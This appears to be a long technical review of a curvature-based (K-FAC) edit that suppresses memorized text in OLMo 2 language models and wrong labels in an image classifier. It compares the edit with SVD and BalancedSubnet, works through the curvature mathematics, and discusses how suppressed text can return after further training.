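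Merullo and colleagues' edit of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 gives some indirect evidence. The edited model still recites 16.1% of the famous quotations it had memorized, but only 3.4% of the memorized passages from its training data. Famous quotations probably occur many times in that data, so the gap fits the prediction. However, the eight-token test for quotations is easier to pass than the 48-token test for the other passages. Merullo and colleagues also tried an edit based on singular values, which doesn't average over any data, and it left almost the same gap (17.5% and 3.0%), so the quotations may be harder to remove by any method. Sorting memorized passages by their number of copies in the training data would be a more direct test.

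By contrast, duplicating an example lowers its Feldman memorization score, which compares models trained with and without that example. Removing one of twenty copies changes the model little, so the score is highest for examples without copies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adapted the score for a network that predicts sums of digits. Among examples containing a 9, the ten most memorized each appeared exactly once in the training set. The averaging argument fits memorization of examples without copies better than recitation of widely copied text.

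### Confident predictions

Confidence lowers curvature in the weights too, so a direction can also look flat because the model is already sure of its answer. Logistic regression, a simple model that chooses between two labels, shows how. It gives the first label a probability p that depends on w·x, where w is the list of weights and x is the input. The gradient of the log probability is (1 − p)x for the first label and −px for the second. Weighting the two outer products by the probabilities of their labels gives

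p(1 − p)² xxᵀ + (1 − p)p² xxᵀ = p(1 − p) xxᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For models with more than two possible outputs, the corresponding factor is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is now the list of output probabilities. This matrix also shrinks to zero as one probability approaches 1.

Suppose the memorized example's input has a squared length of 200, so its curvature is 50 when p is 0.5. The table shows how the example's private direction flattens as the model becomes more confident.

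| Probability of the memorized label | Curvature on that example | Average over 1,000 examples | Copies needed to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 0.018 | 56 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.002 | about 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | more than the dataset holds |

Confidence therefore weakens the prediction about duplicates. A passage that occurs hundreds of times contributes more terms to the average, but the model's output on it is also likely to be more confident, which makes each term smaller.

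This effect qualifies the finding that memorized examples are sharp. Image classifiers usually fit unusual or mislabelled images less confidently than easy ones. If a classifier gives a memorized label a probability of 0.99 and an easy label 0.999, then, other things being equal, the memorized image still has about ten times the curvature of the easy one.

In language models, the order may be reversed. The unedited OLMo 2 model has a perplexity of about 19 on ordinary held-out text, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 19. In a recited passage, the correct token has to be the model's first choice at every step, and its probability is often close to 1. A recited passage could therefore have low curvature even before any averaging. The single-example studies of image classifiers mostly measured input curvature, so they do not settle whether it does.

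The same effect appears in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights with high Fisher values on earlier tasks. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that these values nearly vanish when the network classifies the old examples correctly and confidently, so the method underestimates how much those weights matter. According to *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026), an example's contribution to a Fisher value shrinks as ε² when the correct class has a probability of 1 − ε.

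That rate applies when the calculation uses the labels in the data. Merullo and colleagues instead draw labels from the model's own predictions, so the contribution shrinks only in proportion to ε. For ε = 0.01 in logistic regression, the factor is 0.0099 rather than 0.0001. An example the model predicts confidently still contributes far less curvature than one it is uncertain about.

Low curvature of this kind does not make a direction safe to delete. In logistic regression, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to w·x = 4.6. Deleting the component of w along x brings w·x to 0 and the probability to 0.5. The Fisher approximation predicts a divergence of about 0.10 between the old and new predictions, but the actual divergence is 0.64, because the loss is flat near the trained weights and steeper farther away. This may partly answer the question Bernstein and colleagues raise of how a local measurement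 can guide such a large edit.

### Influence functions

A single example can move the weights a long way along a direction that few other examples depend on. Influence functions estimate the size of this effect by multiplying the example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Grosse and colleagues give the influence of an example with loss L on a quantity f as −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss.

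*DiffInf* (2026) uses the same formula to measure an example's influence on itself. If g is the gradient of the example's loss, and H has eigenvectors uₖ with eigenvalues λₖ, then

self-influence = gᵀH⁻¹g = Σₖ (g·uₖ)² / λₖ

In the dataset of 1,000 examples, a gradient component of length one adds 1 to the self-influence along the shared direction and 1/0.05 = 20 along the private one. Any change along the shared direction raises the loss on all the other examples, which limits how far one example can move the weights. The other examples impose no such limit along the private direction.

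*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* also describes cross-influence, the effect of one training example on the predictions for another. A perfectly private direction can produce a lot of self-influence but no cross-influence.

In practice, researchers add a small constant (damping) to every eigenvalue because dividing by numbers close to zero is unstable. With a constant of 0.1, the contributions of 1 and 20 become 0.9 and 6.7, so damping removes much of the extra weight on flat directions. With a very large constant, the calculation reduces to comparing gradients while ignoring curvature, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes.

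Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested how much the flat directions matter by restricting the calculation to different ranges of curvature. They found that the low-curvature components were essential for good attribution estimates. Their full method had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the results of retraining in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged over several models. The importance of the low-curvature components supports the link between flat directions and individual examples without relying on recitation tests, though it concerns training examples in general, not only memorized ones. Klochkov and Liu suggest a similar division for language models, with general language in the sharpest directions and more specific content in the flat ones.

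Self-influence is still an unreliable measure of memorization, because it also depends on the size of the gradient. *DiffInf* relies on mislabelled examples keeping large gradients near the end of training, while well-fitted examples have small gradients. But a network that has fully memorized a wrong label can fit that example well too.

The error can be large in logistic regression. For an example with its own private direction and a probability p of 0.99, the formula predicts that leaving the example out would raise its loss by (1 − p)/p, or about 0.01. But if the weights along that direction started at zero, training without the example would leave them there, so the probability would be 0.5 and the loss would be higher by 0.68. Grosse and colleagues also caution that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks, and interpret the functions as describing changes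 close to the trained weights.

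## How is a weight matrix split and edited by curvature?

Merullo and colleagues run a trained model on a sample of text and use the activations and gradients around a weight matrix to estimate the curvature of the loss with respect to that matrix. They then rewrite the matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, delete the parts with the lowest curvature and add up the rest. The edited matrix has the same shape as the original, and they do not retrain the model afterwards.

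The method edits only the MLP matrices. OLMo 2 is a transformer, and each of its layers has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The MLP block has three matrices. The gate and up projections turn a token's activation vector into a longer one, and the down projection shortens it again.

### Two matrices in place of one

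Let a be the activation vector that enters a matrix W at one token, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output Wa. The gradient with respect to W itself is then gaᵀ. If u and v have length one, the average curvature along the rank-one weight direction uvᵀ is

E[(u·g)² (v·a)²]

where E is the average over tokens. The factor (v·a)² measures how much of the input lies along v, and (u·g)² measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the output along u. A direction is sharp only if both are large on the same tokens.

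K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of two averages. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, introduced it to speed up training. With A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ], the approximate curvature is

E[(u·g)²] · E[(v·a)²] = (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

For the whole matrix, this gives F ≈ G ⊗ A, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of G with that entry times A. The eigenvalues of G ⊗ A are the products of each eigenvalue of G with each eigenvalue of A. The eigenvector for each pair, reshaped into a matrix, is the rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u is the eigenvector of G and v is the eigenvector of A.

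Storing A and G takes far less space than storing the full Fisher matrix. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, has about 45 million entries. Its Fisher matrix would have about 45 million rows and columns, or about 2 quadrillion entries, and would take up about 8 petabytes at four bytes per entry. A and G have about 17 million and 121 million entries, and together take up about 0.55 gigabytes.

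To estimate A and G, Merullo and colleagues run OLMo 2 on about 20 million tokens from its training mixtures, in sequences of 512 tokens. They sum aaᵀ and ggᵀ over every position except the last in each sequence, then divide by the number of positions. The dimensions of these sums don't depend on the amount of text.

The gradient g depends on which next token counts as correct. Averaging over every possible token would be too slow, so Merullo and colleagues draw tokens at random from the model's own predictions. Martens and Grosse found that a single pass with randomly drawn labels was enough for a good estimate.

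### Scoring the pairs

Let G have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … with eigenvectors u₁, u₂, …, and let A have eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …. Both sets of eigenvectors are at right angles, so W is exactly equal to

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

In matrix form, C = U_GᵀWU_A, where the columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors. This decomposition has one part for every pairing of an output direction with an input direction, or about 45 million parts for a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs. The singular value decomposition of the same matrix has at most 4,096 parts.

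The score of a pair is its approximate curvature:

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢμⱼ

The scores add up to the total curvature mass, M_tot = (Σλᵢ)(Σμⱼ). The edit keeps the pairs with the highest scores, adding them one at a time until their combined score reaches a chosen fraction ρ of M_tot. If S is the set of kept pairs, the edited matrix is

W_edited = Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎∈S Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ

where M is a table with 1 for each kept pair and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry.

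Merullo and colleagues edit the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32, in the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, with ρ = 0.6. They edit the up and down projections of layers 0 and 11 in their image classifier, with ρ = 0.75. For OLMo 2, they tried thresholds from 60% to 90% and combinations of up to three layers, so the final threshold is the most severe one they tested. They compared the settings on half of 1,000 memorized passages and kept the other half for the final evaluation. They therefore needed examples of memorized text to choose the settings, though not to compute the curvature. Goodfire suggests that future work could choose the settings from the dataset's statistics alone.

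### A worked example

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) again, suppose A has eigenvalues 10 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), so most of the activation lies along (1, 1). Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 for the first output neuron and 1 for the second, so the loss is more sensitive to the first. The total curvature mass is then (4 + 1)(10 + 1) = 55.

| Output neuron | Input direction | Score | Rows of this part of W | Running share of curvature mass | Rows of the matrix if the edit stops here |
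|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | 40 | (2, 2), (0, 0) | 73% | (2, 2), (0, 0) |
| Second | (1, 1) | 10 | (0, 0), (2, 2) | 91% | (2, 2), (2, 2) |
| First | (1, −1) | 4 | (1, −1), (0, 0) | 98% | (3, 1), (2, 2) |
| Second | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0), (−1, 1) | 100% | (3, 1), (1, 3) |

A 60% threshold keeps only the first pair, so the second output neuron no longer responds to any input. A 75% threshold keeps two pairs. The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for (1, 1) and zero for (1, −1), so it would no longer respond to a memorized sentence with that activation.

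A simpler edit would truncate only one of the two bases. Truncating the activation basis deletes an input direction for every output, and truncating the gradient basis deletes an output direction for every input. In this example, either truncation leaves a matrix of rank one. The 75% threshold happens to give the same result as truncating the activation basis. The 95% threshold deletes only the second neuron's response to (1, −1), which neither truncation can do. The edited matrix has rows (3, 1) and (2, 2), which are not multiples of each other, so it still has full rank.

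Merullo and colleagues write that their edits of OLMo 2 retain full rank, unlike low-rank truncation, which can make a model drop function words or lose coherence. The procedure does not guarantee full rank, as the 60% and 75% thresholds show. A matrix with more outputs than inputs keeps full rank only if every input direction, including the one with the smallest eigenvalue, appears in at least one kept pair. Whether that happens at a 60% threshold depends on how steeply the eigenvalues fall.

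### Should the score include the weights?

The score λᵢμⱼ depends on the activations and gradients but not on the coefficient Cᵢⱼ. A pair can therefore rank highly even if W has almost no component along it. Deleting the pair changes the weights by Cᵢⱼ, so the usual second-order estimate of the resulting increase in loss is

½ λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ²

*EigenDamage* (Wang, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) used this estimate to shrink image classifiers. The method adds up the scores in each row and column of C and removes the rows and columns with the lowest totals, which deletes whole input or output directions and so lowers the rank. In one test on CIFAR-100, removing about 97% of a network's weights and then retraining it reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 65.2%, whereas five methods that removed whole channels in the original coordinates reached at most 60.7%. The K-FAC eigenvectors therefore seem to be a good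 basis for finding parts that a network can do without, although the experiment did not test memorization.

Wang and colleagues also warn that the second-order estimate becomes inaccurate when an edit removes many parts together. They suggest removing a few at a time and retraining between rounds. Merullo and colleagues remove all the selected pairs at once, so λᵢμⱼ ranks the pairs but doesn't reliably predict the damage from removing them.

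A public code project, *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, aims to reproduce the edit on the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 and compare λᵢμⱼ with the modified score λᵢμⱼ|Cᵢⱼ|². In the worked example, the squared coefficients are 8, 8, 2 and 2, so the modified scores are 320, 80, 8 and 2. The pairs stay in the same order, but the first now accounts for 78% of the total, so a 75% threshold keeps one pair instead of two.

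The project's description gives only "expected results" from the original paper and reports no measurements of its own for either score, so it neither confirms the original findings nor shows which score works better. The modified score is the natural choice for pruning, which aims to leave the loss unchanged. It may be worse at removing memories, because a memory with a large coefficient along a rarely used direction would score higher and be more likely to be kept.

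### When activations and gradients are linked

K-FAC's product of averages is exact if the squared activations and squared gradients are statistically independent. Martens and Grosse call the product a major approximation that probably never becomes exact under realistic assumptions. They show that the error would vanish if activations and gradients followed a joint Gaussian distribution. In a small digit classifier, K-FAC still reproduced the coarse structure of the exact Fisher matrix.

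Memorized text may fit this assumption poorly, because a Gaussian distribution has few extreme values and a private direction may be active on only a few tokens. Suppose (u·g)² and (v·a)² are both 100 on one token out of 1,000 and zero on the rest. The true average curvature is 100 × 100/1,000 = 10. K-FAC multiplies two averages of 0.1 and gets 0.01, because it divides by the number of tokens twice.

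K-FAC may therefore rank some private directions as flatter than the exact Fisher matrix would. This error would help an edit that removes flat directions, and a more accurate ranking could leave more memories in place. But if the model is already confident about a memorized token, the gradient there is small just when the activation is large, and K-FAC overestimates the curvature instead. Bernstein and colleagues avoid the problem by computing exact Fisher matrices, one layer at a time, for much smaller networks.

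The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, fixes part of this error. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep K-FAC's eigenvectors but replace each product of eigenvalues with the average curvature measured along that pair:

sᵢⱼ = E[(uᵢ·g)² (vⱼ·a)²]

In the example with 1,000 tokens, EK-FAC gives the correct value of 10. George and colleagues prove that its squared error, summed over all entries of the Fisher matrix, is never larger than K-FAC's. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the correction takes one extra pass over the data. It also requires storing one number for every entry of W, because the scores can no longer be computed from two short lists of eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues already use EK-FAC to compute influence functions for large language models. Using it in the edit would only require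 replacing Πᵢⱼ with sᵢⱼ.

EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues but not the directions, which may be a poor choice because the true eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix need not have the form uvᵀ. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact Hessian with K-FAC in four steps to measure how much each simplification contributes to the total error. They used small eight-layer networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits.

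| Step | Share of error after 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix | 3.5% | 2.6% | 0.04% |
| Ignoring links between layers | 6.7% | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| Using K-FAC's directions | 29.6% | 26.8% | 50.7% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues instead of EK-FAC's | 60.2% | 58.1% | 41.0% |

Wrong eigenvalues caused most of the error early in training, but wrong directions caused more after 1,000 epochs. EK-FAC might therefore help less in networks that have trained long enough to memorize their data. These results may not apply to the edit, though, because Hong and colleagues measured errors in the inverse of the curvature matrix, which depends most on flat directions, and did not test transformers.

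### Links between layers and tokens

K-FAC, as Merullo and colleagues use it, also treats each weight matrix separately. Martens and Grosse found that ignoring the links between layers in their small digit classifier approximated the inverse Fisher matrix reasonably well but the Fisher matrix itself poorly. K-FAC training uses the inverse, while the edit uses the Fisher matrix.

The missing links can affect the result of editing several matrices together, though they do not affect the ranking of pairs within one matrix. Suppose two matrices each have a direction with curvature 1, and the Fisher entry linking the two directions is 0.9. Deleting a component of length one from either matrix alone raises the loss by about 0.5. Deleting both raises it by 1.9 if the changes reinforce each other and by 0.1 if they offset each other. The edit of OLMo 2 changes six matrices. Within each layer, the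 model multiplies the outputs of the gate and up projections together, so strong links between those two matrices are likely.

Merullo and colleagues also add up their statistics one token at a time, which ignores correlations between the gradients at different tokens. If a weight direction affects several tokens in a recited passage, K-FAC leaves out some of that direction's curvature on the whole passage.

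The smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate because numerical error can be as large as they are. Merullo and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their edit. That is reasonable for pairs far below the cutoff, since the edit deletes them all regardless of their order. The error could matter more for pairs near the cutoff, and for analyses that compare groups of directions within the flat end.

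### Rescaling the network

Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of its loss without changing its predictions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this to argue against explaining generalization by flatness alone. The edit relies on a weaker claim, since it only compares the curvature of directions within one matrix.

Rescaling a whole matrix multiplies every pair's score by the same factor, so the edit keeps the same pairs, but rescaling single neurons can change which pairs it keeps. OLMo 2 multiplies each output of the up projection by a gate value and passes the result to the down projection. So multiplying one row of the up matrix by any nonzero number and dividing the matching column of the down matrix by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged.

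Two networks with identical predictions can behave differently after the same edit. Suppose the matrix in the worked example is an up projection, and we divide its second row by 4 and multiply the matching column of the down matrix by 4. This leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the gradient at the second output becomes four times as large, so its eigenvalue in G rises from 1 to 16. The two pairs that use the second output now score 160 and 16, while the two that use the first still score 40 and 4. With a 60% threshold, the edit now keeps part of the second neuron's response and removes all of the first's, the opposite of what it did before.

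The modified score avoids the problem in this example. The second neuron's squared coefficients fall by the same factor of 16 as its curvature rises, so the scores remain 320, 80, 8 and 2. In a real matrix, the eigenvectors of G mix many neurons, and rescaling one neuron also rotates the eigenvectors, so the modified score would change too. Martens and Grosse describe a broad class of transformations under which K-FAC is essentially invariant, but this applies to its use in training, where the inverse Fisher matrix compensates for the change of scale. An edit that ranks eigenvalues and deletes the smallest does not have this invariance.

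*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) argues that rescaling changes gradients as well as curvature, so the same objection would count against training by gradient descent, which works well. Training also does not set each neuron's scale arbitrarily. Weight decay, for example, favours a balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The objection therefore shows only that the ranking in OLMo 2 could be an accident of scale. This could be tested directly by rescaling the rows of the up matrices at random, compensating in the down matrices and repeating the edit.

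## What happens to recitation when flat directions are removed?

Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized and ordinary text already use different parts of the curvature basis. They ran both through OLMo 2 and compared the activations with a ratio:

‖Cx_mem‖ / ‖Cx_clean‖

Here x is the activation vector entering an MLP matrix, and C is a part of that matrix. If C is a rank-one part uvᵀ and u has length one, then ‖Cx‖ equals |v·x|, so the ratio depends only on the input direction v. Merullo and colleagues therefore needed only the eigenvectors of the activations for this test, though they ordered these eigenvectors by the full curvature scores.

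The clearest reported difference for the 7-billion-weight model is at layer 22. The flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to clean text, and the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to clean text. Between these groups, sharper directions responded relatively more to clean text, as expected. Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in only a few places and without this ordering. In the last layer, the directions with the largest singular values responded more to memorized text, the opposite of what would be expected if they held general knowledge.

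A difference of about a quarter still leaves a lot of overlap, so deleting the flat half will also change how the model processes ordinary text. Part of the difference may come from the type of text. The memorized samples that Merullo and colleagues print include lists of HTML tags, runs of numbers, website notices and Bible verses, which are probably less common in a random sample of clean text.

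### Recitation after the edit

Merullo and colleagues edited layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the curvature mass, and tested the edit on 512 famous quotations and 500 held-out memorized passages from Dolma, a collection of OLMo training text. Goodfire's companion article describes the Dolma passages as training data for the methods, but the paper's appendix describes a held-out half of the memorized set.

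They measured exact and near-exact recitation. Near-exact recitation can differ from the original by up to a quarter of the tokens, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. Perplexity on separate clean text measures how much the edit damages ordinary prediction, and lower is better. The table compares the curvature edit with an edit based on singular values and with BalancedSubnet, a method that trains on examples of the text to be removed.

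| Model | Edit | Dolma passages, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, near-exact | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B | Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B | Curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
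| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |

All three methods nearly eliminate exact recitation of the Dolma passages, but they raise the larger model's perplexity by 18% to 24%. The methods differ more on the quotations, where BalancedSubnet leaves more than half intact, while the curvature edit removes most of them even though it used no quotations.

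The curvature edit has only a small advantage over SVD in the 7B model. The two edits differ by two Dolma passages and about seven quotations, which could easily be chance, and SVD has slightly lower perplexity. SVD also changes only one layer, removing half of the singular values from the gate projection of layer 21 and 0.5% from the up and down projections. The curvature edit has a clearer advantage on near-exact recitation of quotations, and in the 1B model, where SVD leaves 12 percentage points more of the quotations intact. Merullo and colleagues suggest that SVD works because the matrix is most sensitive along the directions where its inputs vary most, so that singular values partly track curvature, but they did not test this alignment directly.

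The 1B results for Dolma may not be fully held out. Merullo and colleagues describe 650 memorized passages, 125 of them for validation. The unedited model's exact score of 98.46% matches 640 out of 650, but no whole number out of 125. The scores after the curvature and SVD edits also fit a total of 650 better than 125, so the reported results may include passages used to choose the settings.

### How BalancedSubnet works

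*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual weights to delete. It needs a set of memorized sequences and a set of ordinary ones. Each weight starts with a random score. At every step, the method temporarily deletes the highest-scoring weights in each layer, runs the model on a mixture of both sets and computes

loss = w · (loss on ordinary text) − (1 − w) · (loss on memorized text)

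Training adjusts the scores to lower this total, while the weights keep their original values. Deleting a weight is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. The method therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if the deletion step were smooth. Merullo and colleagues set w to 0.7 and the share of deleted weights to 0.15%.

The same paper also tested a method that estimates the curvature of the loss on the memorized sequences alone, scores each weight by combining its size with its curvature, and deletes the weights with the highest scores. This method uses the sharpness of memorized examples directly, whereas Merullo and colleagues delete directions that are flat on average. The sharpness-based method worked reasonably well in small models but, like the full Fisher matrix, needs too much memory in models with billions of weights.

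BalancedSubnet did poorly on quotations partly because it is meant to remove listed text, and its list contained only Dolma passages. Someone who wants to remove one document might prefer a method that leaves other memorized text alone. But Goodfire notes that BalancedSubnet corrupts some text outside its list and suppresses other memorized text inconsistently. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish removing memorization in general from unlearning, which has a chosen target.

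The methods also differ in what the model writes when its recitation is disrupted. With BalancedSubnet, the 7B model often writes the word "measure" repeatedly, sometimes even on harmless prompts. After the curvature edit, it usually writes fluent text. For a Bible verse that ends with a wedding "furnished with guests", the edited model writes that "the wedding hall was filled with guests", which keeps the content of the verse but not its exact wording.

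The curvature edit preserves general performance better than BalancedSubnet, as Merullo and colleagues claim, only on some models and measures. In the 1B model, BalancedSubnet has lower perplexity. In the 7B model, the curvature edit has lower perplexity but changes the ranking of likely next tokens more. On a scale where 1 means the edited model has the same ten most likely tokens in the same order as the original, BalancedSubnet scores 0.97 and the other two edits, including the curvature edit, score 0.91.

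### How easily a recitation breaks

Exact recitation is very sensitive to small errors, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure and can lead to more errors in the rest of the continuation. If an edit gave each token an independent 7% chance of being wrong, the model would recite only 0.93⁴⁸, or about 3%, of the passages exactly. Exact recitation could therefore fall from 99.9% to 3.4% without the edit erasing most of each passage.

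The same error rate would leave 0.93⁸, or about 56%, of the eight-token quotations intact, but the curvature edit leaves only 16.1%. The edit seems to damage the quotations more per token, so their higher survival gives no real support to the prediction that heavily duplicated text should resist it. This comparison is rough because real errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. Scoring the first eight tokens of the Dolma passages would be fairer.

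Merullo and colleagues also don't report an important control, which is to delete randomly chosen directions until perplexity rises to the same level. Without it, it's hard to tell how much of the drop in recitation comes from choosing flat directions and how much from disturbing late layers at all. The strong SVD result makes this question more pressing. BalancedSubnet provides a partial answer, since it raises the 7B model's perplexity more than the curvature edit does but leaves far more quotations intact.

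The printed samples also give mixed evidence on whether text duplicated many times in the training data survives the edits. The preamble of the US Constitution, which must appear there many times, survives all three edits in both models. A verse from the Gospel of Matthew also survives the curvature edit of the 7B model. But the same edit alters the opening of the first Harry Potter book and the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, and the model no longer continues "Lorem Ipsum" with the stock description of it as dummy text. All of these are common online. Merullo and colleagues chose the examples as familiar prompts and did not count their copies, so the preamble alone is weak support for the prediction.

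### Moving the prompt

A model might stop reciting a passage from one prompt but still recite it from a slightly different one. Merullo and colleagues checked for this with a stress test from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, which varies the position of the prompt. They measured the length of the exact match.

| Edit | Original prompts | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
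| Curvature | 6.6 tokens | 13.3 tokens |
| SVD | 6.3 tokens | 12.8 tokens |
| BalancedSubnet | 4.6 tokens | 9.8 tokens |

They conclude that these edits are more robust than older methods. In the earlier work, matches grew from 19 to 35 tokens after unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen text, and from 23 to 36 after sparse fine-tuning. The newer edits leave shorter matches that grow by fewer tokens, but those matches roughly double in length, a larger proportional increase than with either older method. Results on the original prompts therefore make the curvature edit look more complete than it is, although 13 tokens is still well short of a 48-token recitation.

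### Wrong labels in an image classifier

The image experiment gives clearer evidence that the edit removes memories, because the correct label is known for each memorized image. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer classifier for 300 epochs with 10% random labels, then edited its first and last layers.

| Measure | Before | After curvature edit | After SVD edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images given their wrong training label | 81.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
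| Mislabelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% | 58.9% |
| Accuracy on validation images | 67.0% | 71.7% | 67.8% |

If an edit erased only the wrong labels, the network should classify the mislabelled photographs about as well as photographs it had never seen. The curvature edit comes close. After the edit, 3.5% of the mislabelled photographs still get their wrong label, and the network gives the true label for about 69% of the rest, compared with 71.7% of validation images. The network already had the general knowledge to recognize these photographs, but the memorized labels overrode it.

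The rise in validation accuracy suggests that the memorized labels were also interfering with how the model classified new images. A similar model trained without label noise reached 77.2%, so the edit recovers a little under half of the accuracy lost to the noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Merullo and colleagues give the noisy model's accuracy as 68.7% instead of 67.0%, which would reduce the recovered share to about a third.

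SVD removes just as many wrong labels but restores fewer true ones and barely improves validation accuracy, so the curvature basis has a clearer advantage here than in the 7B language model. However, Merullo and colleagues chose the two layers after comparing edits on these same measures, and they don't describe a separate set of images for the final test, so the exact figures may be slightly too favorable.

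Random labels are also unusually easy to remove from a network's memory. Memorizing them doesn't help the network generalize, so removing them can improve its accuracy. But recited passages contain real grammar and often real facts, and every edit to the language models raised perplexity.

### The effect of weight decay

The separation between memorized and clean data depends on the weight decay used in training. Merullo and colleagues trained several versions of the classifier with the same label noise but weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6. Stronger weight decay usually made the sharp and flat directions differ more in their responses to memorized and clean images, with a large jump at around 0.3. Singular vectors also separated the two kinds of images somewhat better, but less sharply.

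The main experiment used a weight decay of 0.3, a standard setting for this kind of model. At that setting, the sharpest tenth of directions in the last layer responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones. The difference was much larger than in OLMo 2, which may help explain why the edit works so cleanly on the classifier.

Weight decay shrinks weights that the data do not constrain, so it may force general features into fewer directions and leave the rest for individual examples. Merullo and colleagues report only activation ratios for the different weight decay settings, not the results of editing, so it is unclear how well the edit would work on a network trained with little weight decay.

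### Can the text come back?

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories completely, and they expect memorized text to resurface if someone trains or disturbs the edited model further. Goodfire also calls the method immature and warns that it may miss some memorized examples.

Curvature gives some reason to expect that further training on ordinary text will do little to restore the deleted parts of the weights, because such text produces only small gradients along flat directions. Training on the removed passage itself could produce large gradients along those directions and restore more of what was deleted.

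*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found this pattern in a small controlled test of other kinds of weight edit. Training on the removed secret restored it within one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. During training on background text without the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps.

Suppressed text can also return after training that doesn't include it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained commercial language models to expand plot summaries into full passages from Haruki Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced parts of books by more than 30 other authors. Before this training, an average of 7% of the words in a test book appeared in GPT-4o's output as part of matching runs of five or more words. Afterwards, the average across three models was 49%, and some runs were longer than 460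 words. Most of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, so the average overstates how much the models recited at length.

Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect, but training on synthetic stories did very little. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text resembling the original data reactivates the model's memories of it. The developers of the models they studied had trained them not to recite, but had not deliberately deleted any weights. Liu and colleagues could compare versions of Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the developers' training had reduced recitation to almost nothing and that further training on Murakami's novels restored most of it.

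Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied models that had learned email addresses and then become less able to recall them after training on unrelated text. Training these models on their own guesses raised recall by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a matched comparison, it raised recall from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, with no gain in one that had not. Recovery was much weaker after explicit unlearning, so it depends on how the information became inaccessible.

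*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that gradient ascent often hides knowledge that returns after harmless training. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that resists such recovery better. After 1,000 steps of retraining on two of five removed topics, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three.

These differences may depend on whether a method changes the weights that store the information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting invented people's personal details in known weights of OLMo models. It scored each unlearning method by how well its changes picked out those weights, where 0.5 is chance. The best existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses in the 1B model, even though it suppressed the answers well. A method given the correct locations scored 0.915.

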